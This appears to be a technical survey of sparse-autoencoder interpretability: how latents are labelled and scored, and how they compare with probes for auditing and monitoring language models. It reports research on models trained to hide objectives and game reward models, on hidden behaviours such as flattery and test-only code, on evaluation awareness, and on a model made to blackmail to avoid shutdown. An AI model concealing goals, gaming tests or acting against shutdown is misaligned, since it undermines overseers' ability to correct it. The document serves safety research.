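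A rare latent may fire in too few passages to name it and test the name. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire roughly ten times in a sample of about 10 million tokens. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents, about 15% never fired in the sample. Much of this was due to the choice of text, since only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

Free-text labels can also be vague or inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with descriptions in a small structured language, which were as accurate and more consistent. Neuronpedia has tried to label latents without the passages, by giving a latent's direction to a model trained to describe activations in words. The results sometimes matched the usual labels, but Neuronpedia says the method still needs proper tests.

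### Scoring a label

Researchers usually test a label by asking a language model to predict from it where the latent fires. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach for neurons in 2023, with a method called simulation. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate activations on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Method | The scorer's task | What it can miss |
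|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict the latent's strength on every token | labels that are too broad |
| Detection | pick the passages on which the latent fires | labels that fit the passage but not the token |
| Fuzzing | judge whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | labels that fit the token but not its context |
| 0–3 rubric | rate how well the label fits text on which the latent fired | text that fits the label but does not activate the latent |

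On the rubric, 0 means the label is irrelevant to the passage and 3 means it cleanly identifies the activating text. The rubric measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, or whether the latent fires when the concept is present, because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. A latent that fails to fire on some cases because of absorption could therefore still score 3 on every passage where it does fire.

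Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. They recommend using more than one method, because a label that scores well on fuzzing but poorly on detection probably describes the right tokens and omits the context.

Detection can still make a label look far more precise than it is. Suppose a latent fires in one passage out of 10,000, and its label fits 90% of those passages and 1% of the others. The label would score 94.5% on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. But a million ordinary passages would contain 90 that fit the label and activate the latent, and about 10,000 that fit the label but do not activate it. Fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would therefore activate the latent.

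Random negative examples rarely reveal that a label is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" omits that condition, but random passages seldom contain the word, so the scorer has little chance to make a mistake.

Delisle and Tan used a stricter protocol in their study of massive activations. They took the passages for writing and testing labels from separate articles, and included examples from every quarter of the activation range. Their harder negatives were passages on which the latent did not fire but another latent with a similar direction did. Two language models each wrote labels and tested the other's.

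### Scores that do not depend on the label

The way a test is built can also reveal its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for latents in GPT-2 small. Correctly marked passages averaged 1.9 marked tokens and incorrectly marked passages averaged 3.6, because the software used different rules to place the marks. A program that only counted marks, and was given how many to expect in incorrect passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

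Chen found no sign that the language models were using the count. He retested one model after removing the difference in marks, and its score did not change. He does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if a program can score 0.97 without using the label. A better report would also give the score for labels shuffled between latents. On ordinary passages without the giveaways, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.33 using the real labels and 0.01 using shuffled ones.

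### Revising a label

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that tests and revises a latent's label. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and uses the failures to propose another label.

One latent in a Gemma 2 model was labeled "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The label scored 0.89 out of 1 on detection, but prompts written to fit it activated the latent no more than control prompts did. The agent found that the original passages were in informal French, and prompts based on the revised label activated the latent strongly. The first label would have misled anyone searching for latents about knowledge.

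With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, a revised label ranked first for 79% of latents. This is weak evidence that revision improves labels, because each original label competed with four revisions, and a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The tests were also noisy. Two almost identical labels for the French latent had effects of 1.39 and −0.72 standard deviations on their respective sets of prompts.

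*Automating interpretability with agents*, a 2026 forum post, reports that a labelling agent scored 82%, no better than ordinary Delphi at 84%. Human interpretability researchers scored only 58%, even though they could test prompts and steer the model. The post presents these results as weak evidence that the latents limit the scores, since a latent with several unrelated meanings has no good short label. Alternatively, people may write useful labels that do badly on this test.

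In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish bad labels from bad latents. Their system compares labels from three language models on three scores, then helps a person decide whether the labels missed a spelling pattern or a shared context, or whether the latent fires on unrelated things. The system also shows similar latents side by side, which can reveal arbitrary splits that scoring each latent alone would not. For example, two latents in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary both fire on tokens beginning with "sta". Agreement between the language models helps decide which labels to check first, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share a bias.

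### What a million labels cost

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Testing labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels at $200. Scoring them by both fuzzing and detection, with 100 passages per test, would cost about $12,600 with Llama 70B. Simulation would cost $36,000, or $187,000 if the scorer had to predict one token at a time.

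More recent figures show the same gap. The table scales up costs per latent from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando and from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The Boltz-1 paper studied a model of protein structure and used an intruder test, in which a language model must pick out the example that does not belong.

| Method | Per latent | 32,768 latents | 1 million latents |
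|---|---|---|---|
| One label, untested, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $7 | $200 |
| Repeated testing and revision, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $200 | $6,100 |
| Repeated testing and revision, GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.124 | $4,100 | $124,000 |
| Intruder test, protein model | $0.20 | $6,700 | $204,000 |

The GPT-5.4 projection may be too low, because the same method gives less than a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini. A million latents might therefore cost closer to $400,000. An auditor can avoid most of this expense by labelling the whole dictionary cheaply and testing only the latents that an investigation relies on.

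### Testing what a latent does

A label can predict perfectly where a latent fires and still be wrong about its role in the model's answer. Testing that role requires intervening on the latent. Ablation shows whether the answer to a given prompt depends on the latent, and clamping, which holds the latent at a chosen strength, shows what effects it can have. In the examples that Templeton and colleagues studied, the effects estimated by attribution correlated at 0.8 with those measured by ablation.

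In one example, the prompt quoted John saying he wanted to be alone, then continued "John feels". The researchers measured how much each latent favoured "sad" over "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one responded to people who want to be alone and the other to sadness. The most active latents included two with less informative labels, one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

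Changing the question provides a useful control. The California latent that helped Claude 3 Sonnet answer "Sacramento" had little effect when the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team instead, while the Los Angeles Lakers latent still had a large effect. The California latent was therefore relevant to the question about the state, not just to Bryant in general.

Clamping the "internal conflict" latent made Claude correct its false claim to have forgotten a word, which is good evidence that the direction can change the answer. But clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, so the result does not show that conflict specifically was responsible. It also does not show that Claude was in conflict when it made the false claim. A stronger test would be to clamp unrelated latents to the same relative strength, and to ablate the conflict latent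 in cases where Claude corrects itself without steering.

Some latents can be understood only through their effects on the model's output. EleutherAI found one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation but raises the probability of "she" and "her". Paulo and colleagues found another, in Gemma 2 9B, that makes the model write words about reputation, although the passages on which it fires have no simple description. They therefore proposed intervention scoring, which measures whether a label becomes easier to predict from the model's text after steering. Labels based on effects tended to score slightly better for latents that did poorly on fuzzing. Researchers need to hold the strength of the intervention fixed when comparing scores, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a few words, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the latent's normal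 role.

### Two latents for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two latents, A and B, that look nearly the same but affect the output differently. Both come from a cross-layer transcoder, fire on "green", and directly promote words for green. Suppressing B changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A changed nothing.

Latents A and B differ in which later latents they connect to. Anthropic ranked these connections by how strongly one latent feeds another, weighted by how the two fire together on real text. Latent A mainly feeds latents for hexadecimal colour codes, while latent B feeds latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A would matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from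 the code for green to the code for blue.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always ranked that latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
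|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the passages used for most labels identified the latent that mattered barely more often than guessing. Using downstream connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

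The same problem arises in safety work. Anthropic found several latents related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses. Only one of the latents had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed latents about discussing it. Of these latents, only that one made the model blackmail when amplified. An auditor who chose latents by their labels could easily have picked one that detects talk of desperation but has no effect on this behaviour.

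A latent may be a good detector even if it does not drive the answer, so an auditor needs to know whether its label describes what it detects or how it affects the answer. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes separate descriptions of what activates a latent, the effect of steering it, and how the two are related. To test the first description, a language model writes prompts that fit it and similar prompts that do not, which should leave the latent inactive.

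### One latent from activations to label

The Claude latent that fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" shows how these tests fit together. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it in a short Python function. Several labels fit that observation, so they tried inputs that would distinguish between them.

| Input | Did it fire? | Label ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| the same misspelling in C and Scheme | yes | errors in Python |
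| the same misspelling in an English sentence | no | spelling mistakes in general |
| division by zero, or an invalid input to a function | yes | spelling mistakes in code |

The passages that activated the latent most included array overflows, false assertions such as 1 == 2, and programs that ended with an error. The name "errors in code" fitted all of these, but so far only as a description of what the latent detects.

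The researchers then gave Claude a correct program and clamped the latent to three times its maximum, and Claude predicted an error message. When they gave it the faulty program and clamped the latent to minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. With an extra line prompt at the end, Claude also rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

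On this evidence, "errors in code" is an acceptable label for the latent, but "all errors in code" would be too broad. The researchers suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error, and they did not measure how many real bugs this one misses. A reviewer could therefore treat its activation as a reason to inspect a program, but not its inactivity as a sign that the program is correct.

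### When not to trust a label

Labels are least reliable at low activations. In the Claude dictionaries, ratings on the 0–3 rubric fell as activations weakened. A weak activation may reflect lower model confidence that the concept is present, text that is only related to the concept, or interference from other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that strong activations have the most effect on the model, and that setting very weak ones to zero can make latents more specific with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. A monitor should therefore have an activation threshold, chosen by checking the label at several activation strengths.

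A label may also fail on text unlike the passages used to write it. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without text in Claude's chat format. One latent activates most strongly on passages containing dialogue and mentions of assistants, but it also activates reliably in ordinary chats. When they clamped it to minus twice its maximum activation, Claude described itself as a person. In chats, the latent seems to help represent Claude's identity as an AI assistant, which the label "dialogue" would not suggest. Labels can still fit unfamiliar inputs, as the Golden Gate Bridge label did with photographs, but each one needs checking. The simplest way is to collect new activations from the transcripts under audit and see whether the label still fits.

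Short passages can omit the text that activates a latent. If a latent responds to an instruction given 500 tokens earlier, a 32-token passage will not contain that instruction, and the explainer may attribute the activation to a nearby word instead.

A label can be right about nearly all of a latent's activations and wrong about the few that matter, and errors in these rare contexts are the hardest to catch. If 1% of a latent's activations come from a second, unrelated context, 40 passages chosen at random from those that activate it have a 67% chance of including none from that context. An auditor would need about 300 passages for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who already suspects a particular context can do better by writing prompts for it and checking whether the latent fires.

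## Using features to audit and monitor a model, compared with simpler tools

Most of the good results for sparse autoencoders come from search, where the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for, and most of the bad ones come from detection, where the auditor does. Deciding whether a user wants help with a crime is a detection task, because someone can define the target, collect examples and count how many a detector misses. An auditor who wants to find out whether a new model has picked up an unintended goal has to search, since nobody can collect examples of a goal that hasn't been identified yet. In detection, sparse autoencoders are usually compared with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations.

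### An auditing game with a planted objective

Researchers don't know what is hidden in a real model, so they test search methods on models in which their colleagues have hidden something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about errors in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. The researchers then trained it to conceal this objective.

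Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three of them had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to trick the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the winning teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the losing team had neither. The training data contained documents describing the reward-model errors, so anyone who searched it for the right phrase could read most of the answer. The two kinds of access are also more useful together. A latent that fires at an odd moment gives the auditor something to search for, and the training passages on which it fires most strongly may explain it.

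Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later repeated the game with AI agents in place of people. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. In one attempt, the agent suspected from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain may come from making more attempts. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

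Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to the agents' wins, so it is again hard to credit the SAE alone. Agents have since won without the training data by using natural language autoencoders, a newer tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a difference from earlier work.

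### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

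The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings of texts, and the target model continued them. SAE latents helped little on any type of model. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on average when the researchers had implanted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. Under the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

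The SAE tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token, leaving out tokens where the latents had no common theme. The latents came from Goodfire's dictionary for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so none represented anything the later fine-tuning created.

The latents clearly helped with one model, which a set of documents had made sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and for criticism of government. But two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 runs each, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to success in 14. In another case, the model's hidden habit was to write programs that only pass the given tests. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats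 of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same latents.

Behaviours that researchers implant by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied oddities that models produce without such fine-tuning. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were called `a` and `b`.

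The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also make five requests to an SAE, each returning the names of the 15 most active latents at up to 32 tokens. These requests could return up to 2,400 latent names per question, but they did not improve its predictions. Two other tools for reading activations didn't help either. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, with a second target model, and after an AI agent spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

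The tools' output usually included both the concept that the edit would remove and the behaviour in question, but the transcript already contained both. Opus needed evidence that one caused the other. Steering or ablation can supply such evidence, but the test did not allow them because an agent that could intervene might reproduce the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. The null result therefore applies to reading a list of latents, not to using the list to choose experiments.

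### Latents in Claude's system cards

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* contains one of the most detailed examples of an audit with latents. The audit examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the test is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

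Anthropic compared the model's activations at different stages of training and found that latents related to tests had become more active. *Tim Hua's Shortform* identifies them as SAE latents. One, labeled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

When the researchers inhibited this latent, Claude became more likely to act unethically. In one scenario, it had been refusing to train a system on user data marked "do not use", but with the latent inhibited it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another, Claude managed a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It normally recognised the scenario as a test and declined to continue, but with the latent inhibited it kept production at maximum while a clinic downstream reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. Even so, none of the interventions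 raised the rate of concerning behaviour above that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic checked whether such latents also matter in undisturbed runs, using 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model gave to 100 honeypot prompts. Among the responses that did not mention being in a test, the activity of four such latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The latents had helped reveal a weakness in the tests, but they would be poor at flagging misbehaviour in individual conversations.

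The audit may not have needed an SAE for all of this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praises the Sonnet 4.5 work as useful interpretability but credits a much simpler method. The researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it. The system card describes a mix of supervised and unsupervised methods. The SAE specifically helped show which concepts had changed during training. Once the researchers knew that evaluation awareness was the issue, they could use a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for suppressing it.

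Anthropic has continued to use SAEs for later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, a list of everything active in a transcript was too long to study, so the company used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and the use of gradients to find the latents that affected the model's output. These latents have names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

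Readers can easily draw strong conclusions from names like these. In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their null result means for system cards. Two of their co-authors besides Ong work at Anthropic. Their example is a claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought otherwise, and activations alone provide limited evidence of that. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with what someone could learn from the transcript. An audit report could add this comparison with little effort by having one person read the transcript and write down their conclusions before seeing the latents.

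### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct comparison of SAEs and probes for detecting prompts whose author intends harm. The detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained them on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (texts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

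The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did not fit the training set well. Classifiers that used about 20 latents did fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

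The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the signal. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activation for familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

The researchers had expected the opposite result, since a classifier built from a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But the SAE had already revealed one such pattern. Early in the project, a latent for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones unusually well because only the harmless ones included questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training the final detectors. Without that step, the probe might have learned to detect punctuation, so the SAE contributed to the probe's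 near-perfect score.

### A hundred and thirteen tasks

SAEs might be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or a place was in Manhattan. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

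With over a hundred tasks, some methods will do well on some tasks by luck. To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and is then scored on separate test data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average score when data was plentiful and balanced, and made no meaningful difference when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers also failed to beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

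In one example of this last failure, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire at all on the French phrase. An auditor who had read only the latent's name, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this.

SAE classifiers beat the baseline on 2.2% of the tasks when both read only the last token. When the researchers instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% when they also improved the baseline by using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers had worked hard enough on the alternative.

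### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two separate tasks, detecting a concept and steering a model towards it, using 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the automatically generated names of Gemma Scope's SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. Methods that needed examples received 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without it.

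The simplest of these methods, difference in means, needs no training. It calculates one direction,

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

and uses w · x as the detection score for an activation x. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of w to the activation. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent English. A very low rating on any of the three pulls down the whole score.

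| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen with the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | yes | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its name | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |

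Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its name raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The names therefore caused most of its deficit, because the dictionary often had a much better latent than the one whose name matched. But 0.917 is barely above the score for counting words, and someone who has labelled examples could use difference in means instead. A good detector can also be useless for steering, as the linear probe was, with a steering score of 0.098.

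Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They matched latents to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They screened the latents for their effect on the model's output and chose the best steering strength for each one. Latents selected this way steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. Because the method keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, it shows that some latents steer well, but an auditor looking for a particular concept may not find a suitable latent.

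### Why labels give a probe the advantage

A single latent and a linear probe each read one direction in the activation, but the latent's direction is trained to help reconstruct activations, while the probe's is trained to separate two classes. A probe for Llama-3.1 8B can use any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, including any latent's, so with enough labelled data it should match or beat any individual latent on text similar to its training text.

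The gap is largest when a concept is spread over many latents. Suppose that harmful intent consists of 25 perpendicular latent directions in equal parts. The two classes are 4 standard deviations apart along the best direction, and the random variation is the same in all directions. A detector that adds up k of the 25 then has an AUROC of

Φ(4 · √(k/25) ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

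| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.994 |
| 25 | 0.998 |

This resembles what Smith and colleagues saw on familiar prompts, where one latent did badly and about 20 were nearly enough. But it leaves out the ReLU and can't explain the results on unfamiliar prompts, where using fewer directions might have helped.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for these results. Harmful intent may depend on the judgment of whoever labelled the data, and so may not reduce to a few basic concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, as the reconstruction loss suggests. Or it may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case choosing among latents gives no protection against them. They suspect a mixture of these, and now doubt that even an ideal SAE would beat a probe on unfamiliar text. Better SAE training would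 help with missing directions, but not with a concept that is vague to begin with.

### Searching without labels, and DeepMind's change of priorities

None of these comparisons tests the main argument for SAEs, which is that nobody has to define the concept beforehand. Nobody at Google DeepMind had set out to detect question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues also found things they weren't looking for in two of their datasets. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation separated the two classes well because the AI text usually ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar often did not match the official labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label for a quarter of them.

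Kantamneni and colleagues later made both discoveries without an SAE. They found the punctuation problem by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking which tokens scored highest. They still see two advantages in latents. Sites such as Neuronpedia have already collected and named them, and a dictionary can separate several independent patterns, whereas a probe gives only one blended direction. A probe also needs a labelled dataset, which an auditor searching for an unknown goal does not have.

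Nanda draws the same distinction between search and detection in explaining why his team changed course. The team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and, for the first half of that year, judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. He says he learned little from this. The team then began testing SAEs on tasks with measurable outcomes. It found them "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but worse than probes and steering vectors for detecting or changing a known concept.

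Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. The harmful-intent result alone would not have persuaded them, but they also cited negative results from other groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. They did not call SAEs useless, and recommended that researchers work on known faults such as absorption instead of chasing small gains in reconstruction. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

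The case against using SAEs for detection is strong, because several groups reached the same result on different tasks. Nanda's case for using them in search has weaker evidence, mostly individual successes. Where researchers have measured the benefit over many cases, as in *AuditBench*, it has been small. But both the game and the benchmark used planted behaviours, and it is hard to design a fair test of how often a tool reveals something nobody thought to plant.

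### Reading long conversations

One practical obstacle to search is the amount of output. With 100 active latents per token, a 1,000-token answer produces 100,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described a way to shorten the list. A turn-averaged SAE receives the average activation over a whole turn of conversation,

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

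where n is the number of tokens in the turn. It then produces one list of active latents for the turn, so the 1,000-token answer gives about 100 activations instead of 100,000.

The researchers trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a million real conversations. In one test conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. The latents remained useful on turns 150 times the average training length.

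Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two SAEs on larger samples. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. But it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with ordinary latents, which often name specific words, compared with 74% with turn-averaged ones.

Averaging also dilutes brief events. If a feature appears at strength 10 on 5 tokens out of 1,000, it contributes only 0.05 to the average, and the SAE may not detect it. One suspicious command in a long coding session could be missed this way. An auditor could use turn-averaged latents to choose which turns to read, and a per-token detector to find actions that take only a few tokens.

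### What a live monitor costs

Anyone hosting Llama-3.1 8B can run an SAE or a probe on the activations the model already computes when generating text. The table shows how many extra operations this takes at one site in the model. Running Llama itself takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

| Monitor | Extra operations per token | Compared with running Llama | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, or one latent | 8,192 | 0.00005% | 8 kilobytes |
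| All of 32,768 latents | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7% | 270 megabytes |
| All of 131,072 latents | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 7% | 1.1 gigabytes |
| All of 1 million latents | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 51% | 8.2 gigabytes |
| A second model of the same size reading the text | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 16 gigabytes |

Reading a single latent takes as little compute as running a probe only if the latent has its own threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE. Wu and colleagues point out that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs require running the whole encoder, though a BatchTopK SAE that has switched to a fixed threshold does not. A monitor needs the decoder only if it also measures reconstruction error.

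At the speed assumed earlier, a GPU processing a billion tokens would need about 11 hours to run Llama, 11 minutes to run the encoder with 32,768 latents and less than a second to run the probe. Recording 100 active latents per token would take about 400 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for one probe score per token. The times are lower limits because real systems also spend time moving data.

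Preparing a probe is cheap too. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. A serious monitor needs more and harder examples, including harmless requests that look harmful, and people should check at least some of them.

Reviewing the alarms is likely to be the largest expense. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and the detector catches 95. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 10,000 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, these take 500 hours to review. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% cuts this to 50 hours. At these volumes, a small gain in accuracy saves far more money than any reduction in the detector's computation, which is another reason to prefer a probe when it is more accurate than a feature-based detector.

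### Choosing between an SAE and a probe

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can collect examples of the target.

| Situation | Use | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is clear and examples exist | a probe | test it on new sources, languages and jailbreaks |
| The concept is clear but examples are scarce | synthetic examples and a probe, with prompting as a comparison | have people label a small test set |
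| Nobody knows what is wrong | varied prompts, then SAE latents on suspicious transcripts | compare with what a reader finds without the latents |
| A probe works suspiciously well | SAE latents that separate its training classes | remove accidental patterns and retrain |
| A search has found a plausible latent | a probe trained on examples of the same concept | intervene on the model before claiming a cause |

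A company that monitors a model continuously can run probes for known dangers on every token, then apply a large SAE only to the conversations that the probes flag. If these contain 0.1% of all tokens, even the dictionary with a million latents adds only about 0.05% to the compute needed to run Llama. The flagged conversations will not reveal dangers for which nobody has built a probe, so the company should also run the SAE on a random sample of the rest. If a new pattern turns up there and a check against the transcripts confirms it, the company can build a probe for it.

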